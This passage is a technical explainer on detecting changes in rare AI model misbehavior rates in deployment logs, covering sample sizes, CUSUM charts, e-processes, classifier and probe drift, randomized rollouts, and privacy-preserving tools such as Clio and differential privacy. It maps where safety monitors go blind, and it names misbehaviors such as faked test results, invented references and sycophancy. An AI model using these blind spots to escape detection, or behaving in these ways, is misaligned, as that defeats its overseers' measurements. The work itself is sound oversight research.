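With the running example's classifier, the flagged rates of 1.0089% and 1.0178% replace p₁ and p₂. The difference shrinks slightly, to 0.0089 percentage points, but the term in brackets grows from 0.0003 to 0.020 because of the noise from false alarms. The required sample is 7.85 × 0.020 / 0.000089², or about 20 million conversations per model.

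The next table gives the sample needed to detect other changes. The last column is for the better classifier from earlier sections, which flags 100 conversations in a million, 90 of them correctly.

| Change per 100,000 | Perfect labels | Running example's classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 235,000 | 20 million | 280,000 |
| 10 to 15 | 785,000 | 79 million | 950,000 |
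| 10 to 12 | 4.3 million | 495 million | 5.3 million |
| 10 to 5 | 470,000 | 79 million | 600,000 |

People can't supply the perfect labels by reading every conversation, because reading 235,000 of them would take almost 12,000 hours. With Neyman allocation and the running example's classifier, about 40,000 audits, or 2,000 hours of work, per model would be enough to detect the doubling.

Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations for each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Even with perfect graders, comparing two samples of that size would detect a rise in the misbehavior rate from 10 to 20 per 100,000 only 73% of the time, and a rise from 10 to 15 only 29% of the time.

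Testing many behaviors at once increases the risk of false alarms. If no behavior has changed, 20 independent tests at 5% significance have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but raises the sample needed to detect the doubling to about 450,000 conversations per model.

### Why checking every day causes false alarms

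These calculations assume that the developer looks at the results once, after collecting the planned sample. In practice, a dashboard repeats the test every day as data accumulate, and someone reacts the first time it shows a significant difference. Each look gives chance another opportunity to produce one. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the risk of at least one false alarm when two treatments are identical and each test uses 5% significance:

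| Number of looks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a false alarm | 5% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% |

A month of daily checks therefore carries a 25% to 32% risk of a false alarm. The risk grows slowly because successive checks share most of their data, but it reaches 100% with unlimited checks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found severely inflated false-alarm rates in simulated surveys when researchers recalculated an ordinary test after every ten respondents.

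One solution is to plan a small number of checks and use a stricter significance threshold at each. With five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. This suits an experiment with an end date, but monitoring of a deployed model may continue for as long as people use the model.

### CUSUM charts

Factories and hospitals have the same problem, and many use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The chart adds up small excesses over time, so it can detect a lasting increase that no single week makes obvious. The version for counts, as Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, describe it, starts at zero and updates each week:

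C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + Y_t − k)

Here Y_t is the number of cases in week t, and k is a reference value between the normal weekly count λ₀ and the higher count λ₁ that the developer wants to detect. The standard choice is

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

An alarm sounds when C_t crosses a control limit. Suppose a developer labels 100,000 conversations a week accurately, normally finds 10 cases, and wants to detect a doubling to 20. Then k is 10 / ln 2 = 14.4, which the developer rounds to 14. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches 8:

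| Week | Cases | Cases minus 14 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | −6 | 0 |
| 5 (new model) | 17 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 16 | +2 | 5 |
| 7 | 19 | +5 | 10 (alarm) |

Weeks 3 and 6 have the same count, but the excess in week 3 disappears a week later, while the excess in week 6 adds to an earlier one.

The control limit sets the balance between false alarms and delay. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, on monitoring surgeons, describes the two quantities as average run lengths, one for a process that hasn't changed and one for a process that has. For this example, assuming that weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, they are:

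| Control limit | Average weeks to a false alarm | Average weeks to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 700 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 2.3 |

Even an average of 700 weeks between false alarms on each chart isn't excessive for a developer who tracks 20 behaviors, because the 20 charts together would give a false alarm about every 35 weeks.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the true count rises only to 14 a week, the chart with a limit of 8 takes about ten weeks on average to detect the rise. A rule that judges each week separately and sounds the alarm at 21 cases has a similar false-alarm rate, but would take about 21 weeks.

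The chart can't make up for an imprecise classifier. In the running example, a doubling of the misbehavior rate would add nine flags a week, but the weekly count varies by about 32 in either direction by chance alone. One heavy user can also produce a burst of cases, which violates the Poisson assumption. Counting affected users instead of conversations reduces this problem.

The false-alarm rates also depend on how accurately the developer knows the normal count. An estimate from ten weeks of data could easily be wrong by one case a week. If the true count is 11 rather than 10, the time to a false alarm falls from about 700 weeks to about 170. In simulations by Heidema and colleagues, 40% to 60% of charts built on an estimated baseline had shorter run lengths than intended. More data helped little when events were rare. With an average of 0.1 cases per period, the run length still varied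 by 44% from one chart to the next, even with 1,000 periods of baseline data. If the baseline period has no cases at all, the unadjusted chart sounds an alarm at the first case that follows.

Heidema and colleagues raise the control limit enough to guarantee the intended run length with high probability. A version that also used expert knowledge of the likely range of rates detected nine major chikungunya outbreaks from infections in returning travelers, with one false alarm.

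### Tests that stay valid at every look

A CUSUM chart will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. A developer who wants to test one claim, such as "the new model is no worse than the old one", can instead use an e-process, which limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm.

An e-process works like a bet against the claim that the old and new models misbehave equally often. Suppose the developer sends half of users to each model and labels conversations accurately. If the claim is true, each case of misbehavior is equally likely to come from either model. An analyst starts with $1 and multiplies it by 4/3 whenever a case comes from the new model and by 2/3 whenever it comes from the old one. These multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair if the claim is true. The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every case, stop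 at any time, and announce a difference if the money reaches $20, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

If the new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one, two thirds of cases will come from it. After 54 cases, 36 from the new model and 18 from the old, the analyst would have about $21. On average the bet reaches $20 after about 53 cases, or roughly 180,000 conversations per model, though an unlucky run could take far more. The fixed-size test needs a similar number of conversations, but the bet detects only increases and works best for a doubling.

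Nobody knows the size of the change in advance, so *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) spreads the bet over many possible sizes. Choosing a spread that was off by a factor of 10 made the average test less than 5% longer, and one off by a factor of 1,000 made it about twice as long. A large commercial platform for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users, adopted the method in 2015. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar service at Adobe, tested on thousands of real experiments.

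The same idea gives a range of plausible values for the difference between the two rates. The analyst bets separately against each possible value and keeps the values whose bets haven't yet reached $20. Repeating this as data arrive produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true difference. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee for only one look at the data. A common confidence sequence based on the bell curve is at least 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary interval, so it needs more than twice as much data to be as narrow.

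E-processes can also detect a change at an unknown date. *E-detectors* (2022) combines bets that start at different times into a CUSUM-type chart with a guaranteed average time to a false alarm. Unlike the chart above, this one doesn't assume Poisson counts or independent observations. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the user has to specify the normal and changed conditions in advance, and they can't overlap. For example, the normal condition could be a misbehavior rate of at most 10 per 100,000, and the changed condition any higher rate.

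### Adaptive audits over time

Human audits usually arrive gradually too. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that combines continuous checking with the choice of what to audit. Several cheap language models judge each item as it arrives. The method uses past audits to predict how uncertain the human label is, given those judgments, and sets the chance of an audit in proportion to that uncertainty, with a minimum so that every item has some chance of being audited. Inverse-probability weights correct for the uneven selection, and the judges' scores on all items reduce the remaining noise. A betting-based test is then applied to each possible average, and the interval contains the averages that the test doesn't rule out. As with other random audits, poor judges widen the interval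 but don't make it invalid.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. This is how many human labels it needed to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with the best alternative at that width:

| Dataset | What they estimated | True value | Labels needed | Best alternative | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | How often a model agrees with human votes | 62% | 870 | 1,100 | 21% |
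| AllSides | Average political leaning of news articles, from 0 (left) to 1 (right) | 0.52 | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Misinfo | Share of headlines with misinformation | 55% | 616 | 742 | 17% |

In a simulation, having reviewers audit the items the judges disagreed on most was markedly worse than auditing at random. Auditing the items the judges were unsure about was about as good as random. Only learning from the human labels helped, and it saved about 10% of labels.

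None of these tests resembles the running example, which has a prevalence of 0.01%. The prevalence of misinformation was 55%, or 5,500 times higher, and an interval 10 points wide is 1,000 times the running example's prevalence. The method starts learning after about 30 human labels. In the running example, those labels would almost certainly include no true cases, so the minimum audit rate would determine most of the sampling.

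It also assumes that human labels are correct and that the population doesn't change. If a developer updates the model halfway through, the interval no longer describes either version. The developer would have to start a new sequence at each update and compare it with the old one.

### What else can look like a change

Even when a test correctly detects that the misbehavior rate changed after a model update, the update may not be the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in prompts, users and retrieved documents, along with model updates, as reasons to keep monitoring after release.

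Williams and colleagues measured how large these other changes can be. For each behavior, they compared how much the flagged rate varied from week to week within a deployment with how much it changed from one model's deployment to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger. They excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered only two weeks.

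This suggests a modest change after an update is weak evidence about the model. But OpenAI also changed system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and made other adjustments during deployments, and some of the variation within deployments must be sampling noise. The GPT-5.2 sample averaged about 27,000 conversations a week, so a behavior with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce about three flags a week.

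Labeling more conversations from the same week doesn't reduce real variation between weeks, so a developer needs several weeks of data from each model, or data from both models in the same weeks.

Some of the variation may come from a changing mix of users and tasks. Hospitals adjust for a changing mix of patients with a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which accounts for how likely each patient was to die. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a version set to detect a doubling of the odds of death. In that version, the death of a patient with a 2.5% predicted risk adds 0.67 to the sum, while the death of a patient with a 50% risk adds only 0.29. A developer could similarly predict each conversation's risk of misbehavior from its length, task and tools, so that an influx of long coding sessions wouldn't trigger an alarm by itself. The adjustment only covers differences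 that the developer has recorded.

System prompts can change behavior without any change to the model. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that they mostly change how readily a model refuses rather than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. An edited prompt may therefore cause a real change in what users experience, but the developer would be wrong to attribute that change to the new model.

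The classifier may also have changed. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of conversations with AI companions, and their false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 9% of harmless conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%, so switching from Sonnet to Opus could more than double the share of conversations flagged.

A developer who uses a commercial model as the classifier may not know that it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were widespread. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, records the judge's identity, average score and alert rate on every run and compares them with earlier runs. This comparison can show when scores move but not what caused the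 change. A more direct check is to have the classifier rescore the same few thousand saved conversations every week. Since the text stays the same, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the classifier.

This check misses errors that appear only with a new model's replies, a problem that *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls "model shift". The problem can be worse for probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while the underlying model changed. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC barely changed. Resetting the threshold on saved harmless prompts restored the false-positive rate without any new labels.

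### Comparing the old and new models directly

A simple before-and-after comparison is exposed to all of these problems. Developers have three better options, which they can combine.

A randomized rollout gives the new model to a random share of users while the rest keep the old one. Both groups use the product in the same weeks, so changes in user mix, news events and season affect them equally. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes this as canary testing, which engineers use to stop a faulty software release before it reaches everyone. Its test compares event counts between the groups and stays valid however often the results are checked, even if the underlying rates rise and fall during the day.

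Pinterest uses randomized experiments to measure much smaller effects than it could afford to measure by labeling each group separately. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe the system, which covers about 100 experiments a day. It divides posts into buckets by an existing classifier's score, and a language model labels a daily sample to estimate what share of each bucket belongs to the category of interest. The prevalence in any experimental group is then

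sum over buckets of (share of the group's views in the bucket) × (estimated prevalence in the bucket)

The second factor is the same for every group, so a new experiment needs no new labels. Labeling every group every day would take about a billion labels per category per year.

In one experiment, direct labeling gave prevalences of 3.83% and 3.67%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.31). The bucket method gave a similar difference of 0.16 percentage points, but the difference was negative on so many days that a sign test, which counts positive and negative days, gave p < 0.001. Across about 300 checks, the bucket method's 95% interval contained the direct-labeling estimate 92% of the time.

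The sign test probably overstates the certainty because it treats days as independent. The same users stay in the same groups, so a chance imbalance between the groups would push every day's difference in the same direction. The bucket method can also give the wrong size for an effect. In an experiment that filtered out high-scoring posts, it estimated a drop of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 0.70 from direct labeling.

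Xu and colleagues warn that sharing one calibration between groups biases the comparison if posts with the same score are more likely to belong to the category in one group than in the other. This is a serious problem for comparing AI models because a new model changes the text that the classifier reads, whereas Pinterest's experiments mostly change which posts people see. A reply scored 0.6 may therefore have a different probability of being misbehavior under the new model, so each model needs its own calibration. The categories in the published experiments also had prevalences of about 1% to 4%, at least 100 times that of the running example.

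Regenerating replies to the same prompts, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, removes differences in what users ask and doesn't expose anyone to the new model. The main risk is an unrealistic test environment, especially for agents that use tools. To replay coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses. Another model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

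Neither design corrects for a classifier that makes different mistakes on the two models, so each model still needs its own random audit.

| Design | What it controls for | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, same classifier | Changes to the classifier | User mix, system prompts, the new model's style |
| Same prompts, regenerated replies | Differences in prompts | Unrealistic environment, the new model's style |
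| Randomized rollout | User mix and timing | The new model's style |
| New audits before and after | The classifier's errors on each model | User mix, system prompts, reviewers' errors |

A randomized rollout with separate audits of each group covers the most problems, and auditing the flagged conversations is quick if the classifier is precise. With the better classifier, the 280,000 conversations per model needed to detect a doubling would produce about 28 flags for the old model and 53 for the new one. Reviewers could read all 81 in about four hours, without knowing which model wrote which reply, and see whether the increase consists of true cases or false alarms. To find out whether the classifier misses more of the new model's misbehavior, they would still have to audit tens of thousands of unflagged conversations from each group.

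## What privacy protection costs the estimate

Comparing two models may require people to read tens of thousands of unflagged conversations, and privacy rules may forbid that reading. Users tell chatbots about their health, finances and employers' business. A developer can instead have a language model read the conversations and give analysts only totals and general descriptions.

### How Clio works

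Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the best-documented system of this kind, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. It has five main steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Answers to open questions are at most two sentences long and should leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters.
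3. The system drops clusters that have too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a short description.
5. A final check by a model removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information.

Analysts see the descriptions and the cluster sizes but not the conversations. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Reading that many at three minutes each would take people 5,000 hours.

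To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic conversations in 20 known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, but only 84% in a similar test with harmful topics. People also read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety tools, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. An automated privacy check found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the final descriptions.

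These are good results for common topics, but each synthetic category averaged about 5% of the data, 500 times the prevalence in the running example. If Clio misplaced 3% of a million conversations, it would make 30,000 errors, or 300 for every bad conversation.

Clio's privacy protections are also heuristic. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that layered safeguards like these can leak private details, and they argue for formal guarantees. Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack a set of published clusters, and they couldn't identify any users.

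### Minimum group sizes hide rare behaviors

Anthropic uses minimum group sizes to keep low-frequency topics, which might be specific to individuals, out of the results. Because rare misbehavior is also a low-frequency topic, these minimums can exclude it too.

Suppose the privacy rules hide any category with a count below 50 conversations. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study samples of about 250,000 conversations each. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a sample of that size contains about 25 bad conversations, so even a perfect classifier's count would almost never reach 50. Analysts would need more than 600,000 conversations to reach the minimum reliably, and that many for each week or model they wanted to report separately.

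Clustering by topic makes the problem worse because it separates cases of misbehavior. Faked test results end up in clusters of coding conversations, for example, and invented references in clusters about essays. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

A suppressed count can still give an upper limit on the flagged rate. If a yes-or-no question has fewer than 50 "yes" answers in 250,000 conversations, the flagged rate is below 0.02%. This limit doesn't follow if the system suppressed the answer because it came from too few accounts, since one account can have many conversations. Published counts just above the minimum tend to be too high. If a category averages 40 conversations per sample, its count reaches 50 in only about 7% of samples, and it is published only in those samples.

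Anthropic's own safety investigations skip the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results back to accounts. Outside researchers will probably face stricter limits, since Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially.

### Errors that no audit can measure

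Clio's clusters depend on summaries, and a two-sentence summary can easily omit the one sentence in which the model lied. If a classifier would catch 90% of cases from the full text, but only half of the summaries mention the misbehavior, its sensitivity falls to 45% or less. An auditor who can read only the summaries would find that the labels match them and could not discover the missing cases.

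The clusters are also likely to overstate misbehavior. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The instructions for naming clusters also favor clear descriptions of harm, so agreeing with a user may be labeled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic strongly advises against using these clusters to measure how often a behavior occurs. Clio's published accuracy figures do not help, because they apply to conversation topics rather than to judgments about the model's behavior.

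To estimate prevalence, Anthropic recommends questions with fixed answers, which Claude can answer from the full conversation. This avoids losing information through summaries, but the classifier's error rates on live traffic remain unknown if nobody can read the conversations.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one conversation. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. For any possible result,

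probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same must hold with "with" and "without" swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance that many methods set to zero. With ε = 0.1, including a conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is 148.

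The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise with a standard deviation of about √2/ε. In the central version, the developer holds all the true labels, counts them and adds noise once. For a count of 100 and ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, and the published count is within 30 of the true count 95% of the time. The noise doesn't grow with the size of the log, so the standard deviation would still be about 14 for a log ten times as large with 1,000 bad conversations.

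In the local version, software randomizes each label before the developer receives it. It reports the true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. With ε = 1, these probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%. The result is like a classifier with 73.1% sensitivity and a 26.9% false-positive rate, and the Rogan-Gladen formula can correct it. Here the error rates are known exactly, but with a million conversations the standard error is still

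√(0.269 × 0.731 / 1,000,000) / (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 0.096%

This is almost ten times the running example's prevalence of 0.01%. Estimating the prevalence to within half its value would take about 1.4 billion conversations.

The next table compares the two versions at the same ε, assuming that the original labels are correct:

| ε | Central noise, conversations per million | Local noise, conversations per million |
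|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10,000 |

Local randomization protects users from the developer as well as from readers of the published result. That is valuable when the data would otherwise stay on a user's device, but a chatbot company usually has the conversation on its servers already. Only the central version is practical for counting rare misbehavior, and the noise it adds is tiny compared with the 9,999 false alarms from the classifier in the running example.

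### How the privacy budget runs out

Each release from the same conversations reveals a little more, and the ε values add up. Suppose a developer wants to publish counts for 20 categories with a total ε of 0.1, and one conversation could fall into all of them. Each count gets an ε of 0.005, and the standard deviation of its noise rises from 14 to 283. Limiting each conversation to five categories would reduce this to 71. If the categories can't overlap, every count can use the full 0.1.

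When there are many small categories, noise can make some empty ones look populated, even if the categories don't overlap. Among 1,000 empty categories, noise at ε = 0.1 would push the counts of about three above a threshold of 50. *Urania* handles this by giving random keywords to empty clusters that pass its size threshold.

Running an improved classifier on the same log every week at ε = 0.1 would bring the total ε to 5.2 after a year. If the developer protects only single conversations, weekly reports on new conversations avoid this buildup because each conversation appears in only one report. But protection still weakens for each user, since the same users return every week.

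Protecting users also takes more noise within a single release, because one user can contribute many conversations. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) handles this by limiting each user's total contribution. If the limit is ten conversations, the noise has to be ten times as large, or 141 at ε = 0.1. A limit of one reduces the noise to 14 but may discard most of the cases. If ten users have ten bad conversations each, the count falls from 100 to 10, which is smaller than the noise.

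### Measured losses on chatbot logs

Liu and colleagues, who work at Google, built *Urania* as a differentially private alternative to Clio. It clusters conversations privately, adds noise to cluster sizes and keyword counts, and has a language model write each description from the keywords alone. They tested it on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in its output. The totals here include an ε of 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for choosing the list of keywords:

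| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Language-model judges still preferred *Urania*'s summaries to the non-private ones 62% to 70% of the time, so well-written summaries are no evidence of good coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which.

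Most of this loss seems to come from private clustering, which a developer doesn't need to count a behavior defined in advance. Razeghi points out that cluster sizes don't measure such behaviors, since one behavior can span several clusters and the clusters change from one analysis to the next. A single yes-or-no count at ε = 0.1 is more private than any row of the table and far more useful for estimating prevalence.

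Google has since used *Urania* on real traffic. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. They could describe common uses, but the noise ruled out precise comparisons of features such as word counts.

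### Checking labels on public chats

Researchers who can't read private conversations can test the classifier on public ones. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's consumer traffic with automatic classifiers and never read users' messages. According to a Harvard summary, the sample contained about 1.1 million conversations, and software removed personal details before classification. When the researchers linked usage to other data about users, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 people, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

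David Deming, a co-author of the study, explains in his newsletter Forklightning that the classifiers labeled one message at a time, with the previous ten as context. The team compared the classifiers' labels with human judgments on messages from WildChat. Thoughtful Technologist's critique *How People Use ChatGPT* objects that this validation used only 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed.

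A sample that small can give a rough idea of accuracy for common categories, such as whether a message is about work, but it is far too small for a behavior with a prevalence of 0.01%. Even with no false alarms in 149 harmless conversations, the false-positive rate could be 2%, or 200 times the prevalence.

A larger public sample would help estimate the false-positive rate. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), which presents a detector of personal information, uses WildChat for this purpose. But the result may not carry over to private traffic. WildChat's creators offered free chatbot access to people who agreed to share their conversations, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that this might encourage more sensitive or disallowed requests. *WildChat* (2024) reports more toxic content than in other public datasets, though the measured rate depends on the classifier.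 One tool flagged 8.12% of user turns as toxic and another flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%, which implies a kappa of about 0.49.

Validation on WildChat can fail. In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat before Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, where people use the model for different things. Anthropic adds that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations.

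### Who should be allowed to read what

One position is that people should read only conversations whose users have consented. A random audit of these conversations gives an unbiased estimate for consenting users and can measure both false alarms and missed cases. The first limit is the small number of bad conversations available to read. If 10% of users consent, people may read about 100,000 conversations from a log of one million. About ten of those will be bad, so even reading all 100,000 leaves a relative margin of error of about 62%.

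Consenting users may also differ from everyone else. If misbehavior is twice as common among the other 90% of users, an audit estimate of 0.01% corresponds to a true overall rate of 0.019%. The developer could compare flagged rates in the two groups, but with the running example's classifier, a doubling would barely change the flagged rate.

A second position allows a few authorized staff to read flagged conversations, as Anthropic does when it investigates misuse. In the running example, this would expose 111 harmless conversations for every bad one. With the better classifier from earlier sections, it would expose about one harmless conversation for every nine bad ones. More precise classifiers therefore protect privacy as well as saving time. But reading only flagged conversations gives just a lower limit on the prevalence. To look for missed cases, staff would have to read conversations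 that show no sign of a problem.

The strictest privacy protection bars people from reading any conversations. Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons for avoiding human review, including users' privacy and the distress that some conversations could cause reviewers. With aggregate-only analysis, researchers can still cover all the traffic and report flagged rates, trends and comparisons between models, as long as the classifier's errors stay stable. But they can't correct the prevalence estimate for those errors without error rates from another source.

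When misbehavior is rare, forbidding people to read conversations reduces the estimate's accuracy far more than adding noise does. The best compromise is probably to let a few authorized people audit a random sample under strict controls and to publish only the total, with noise added. Such an audit has some precedent, since people read 100 random Claude conversations to validate Clio's summaries.

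Protecting privacy takes more noise for an audit than for a simple count, because the inverse-probability weights let one unflagged conversation count as 129 cases. Keeping secret which conversations were audited makes up for much of this, since outsiders can't know whether reviewers read a particular one. For the two-stratum audit of 10,000 conversations described earlier, the standard error would rise from 41 cases per million to about 53 at ε = 1, or about 80 at ε = 0.1.
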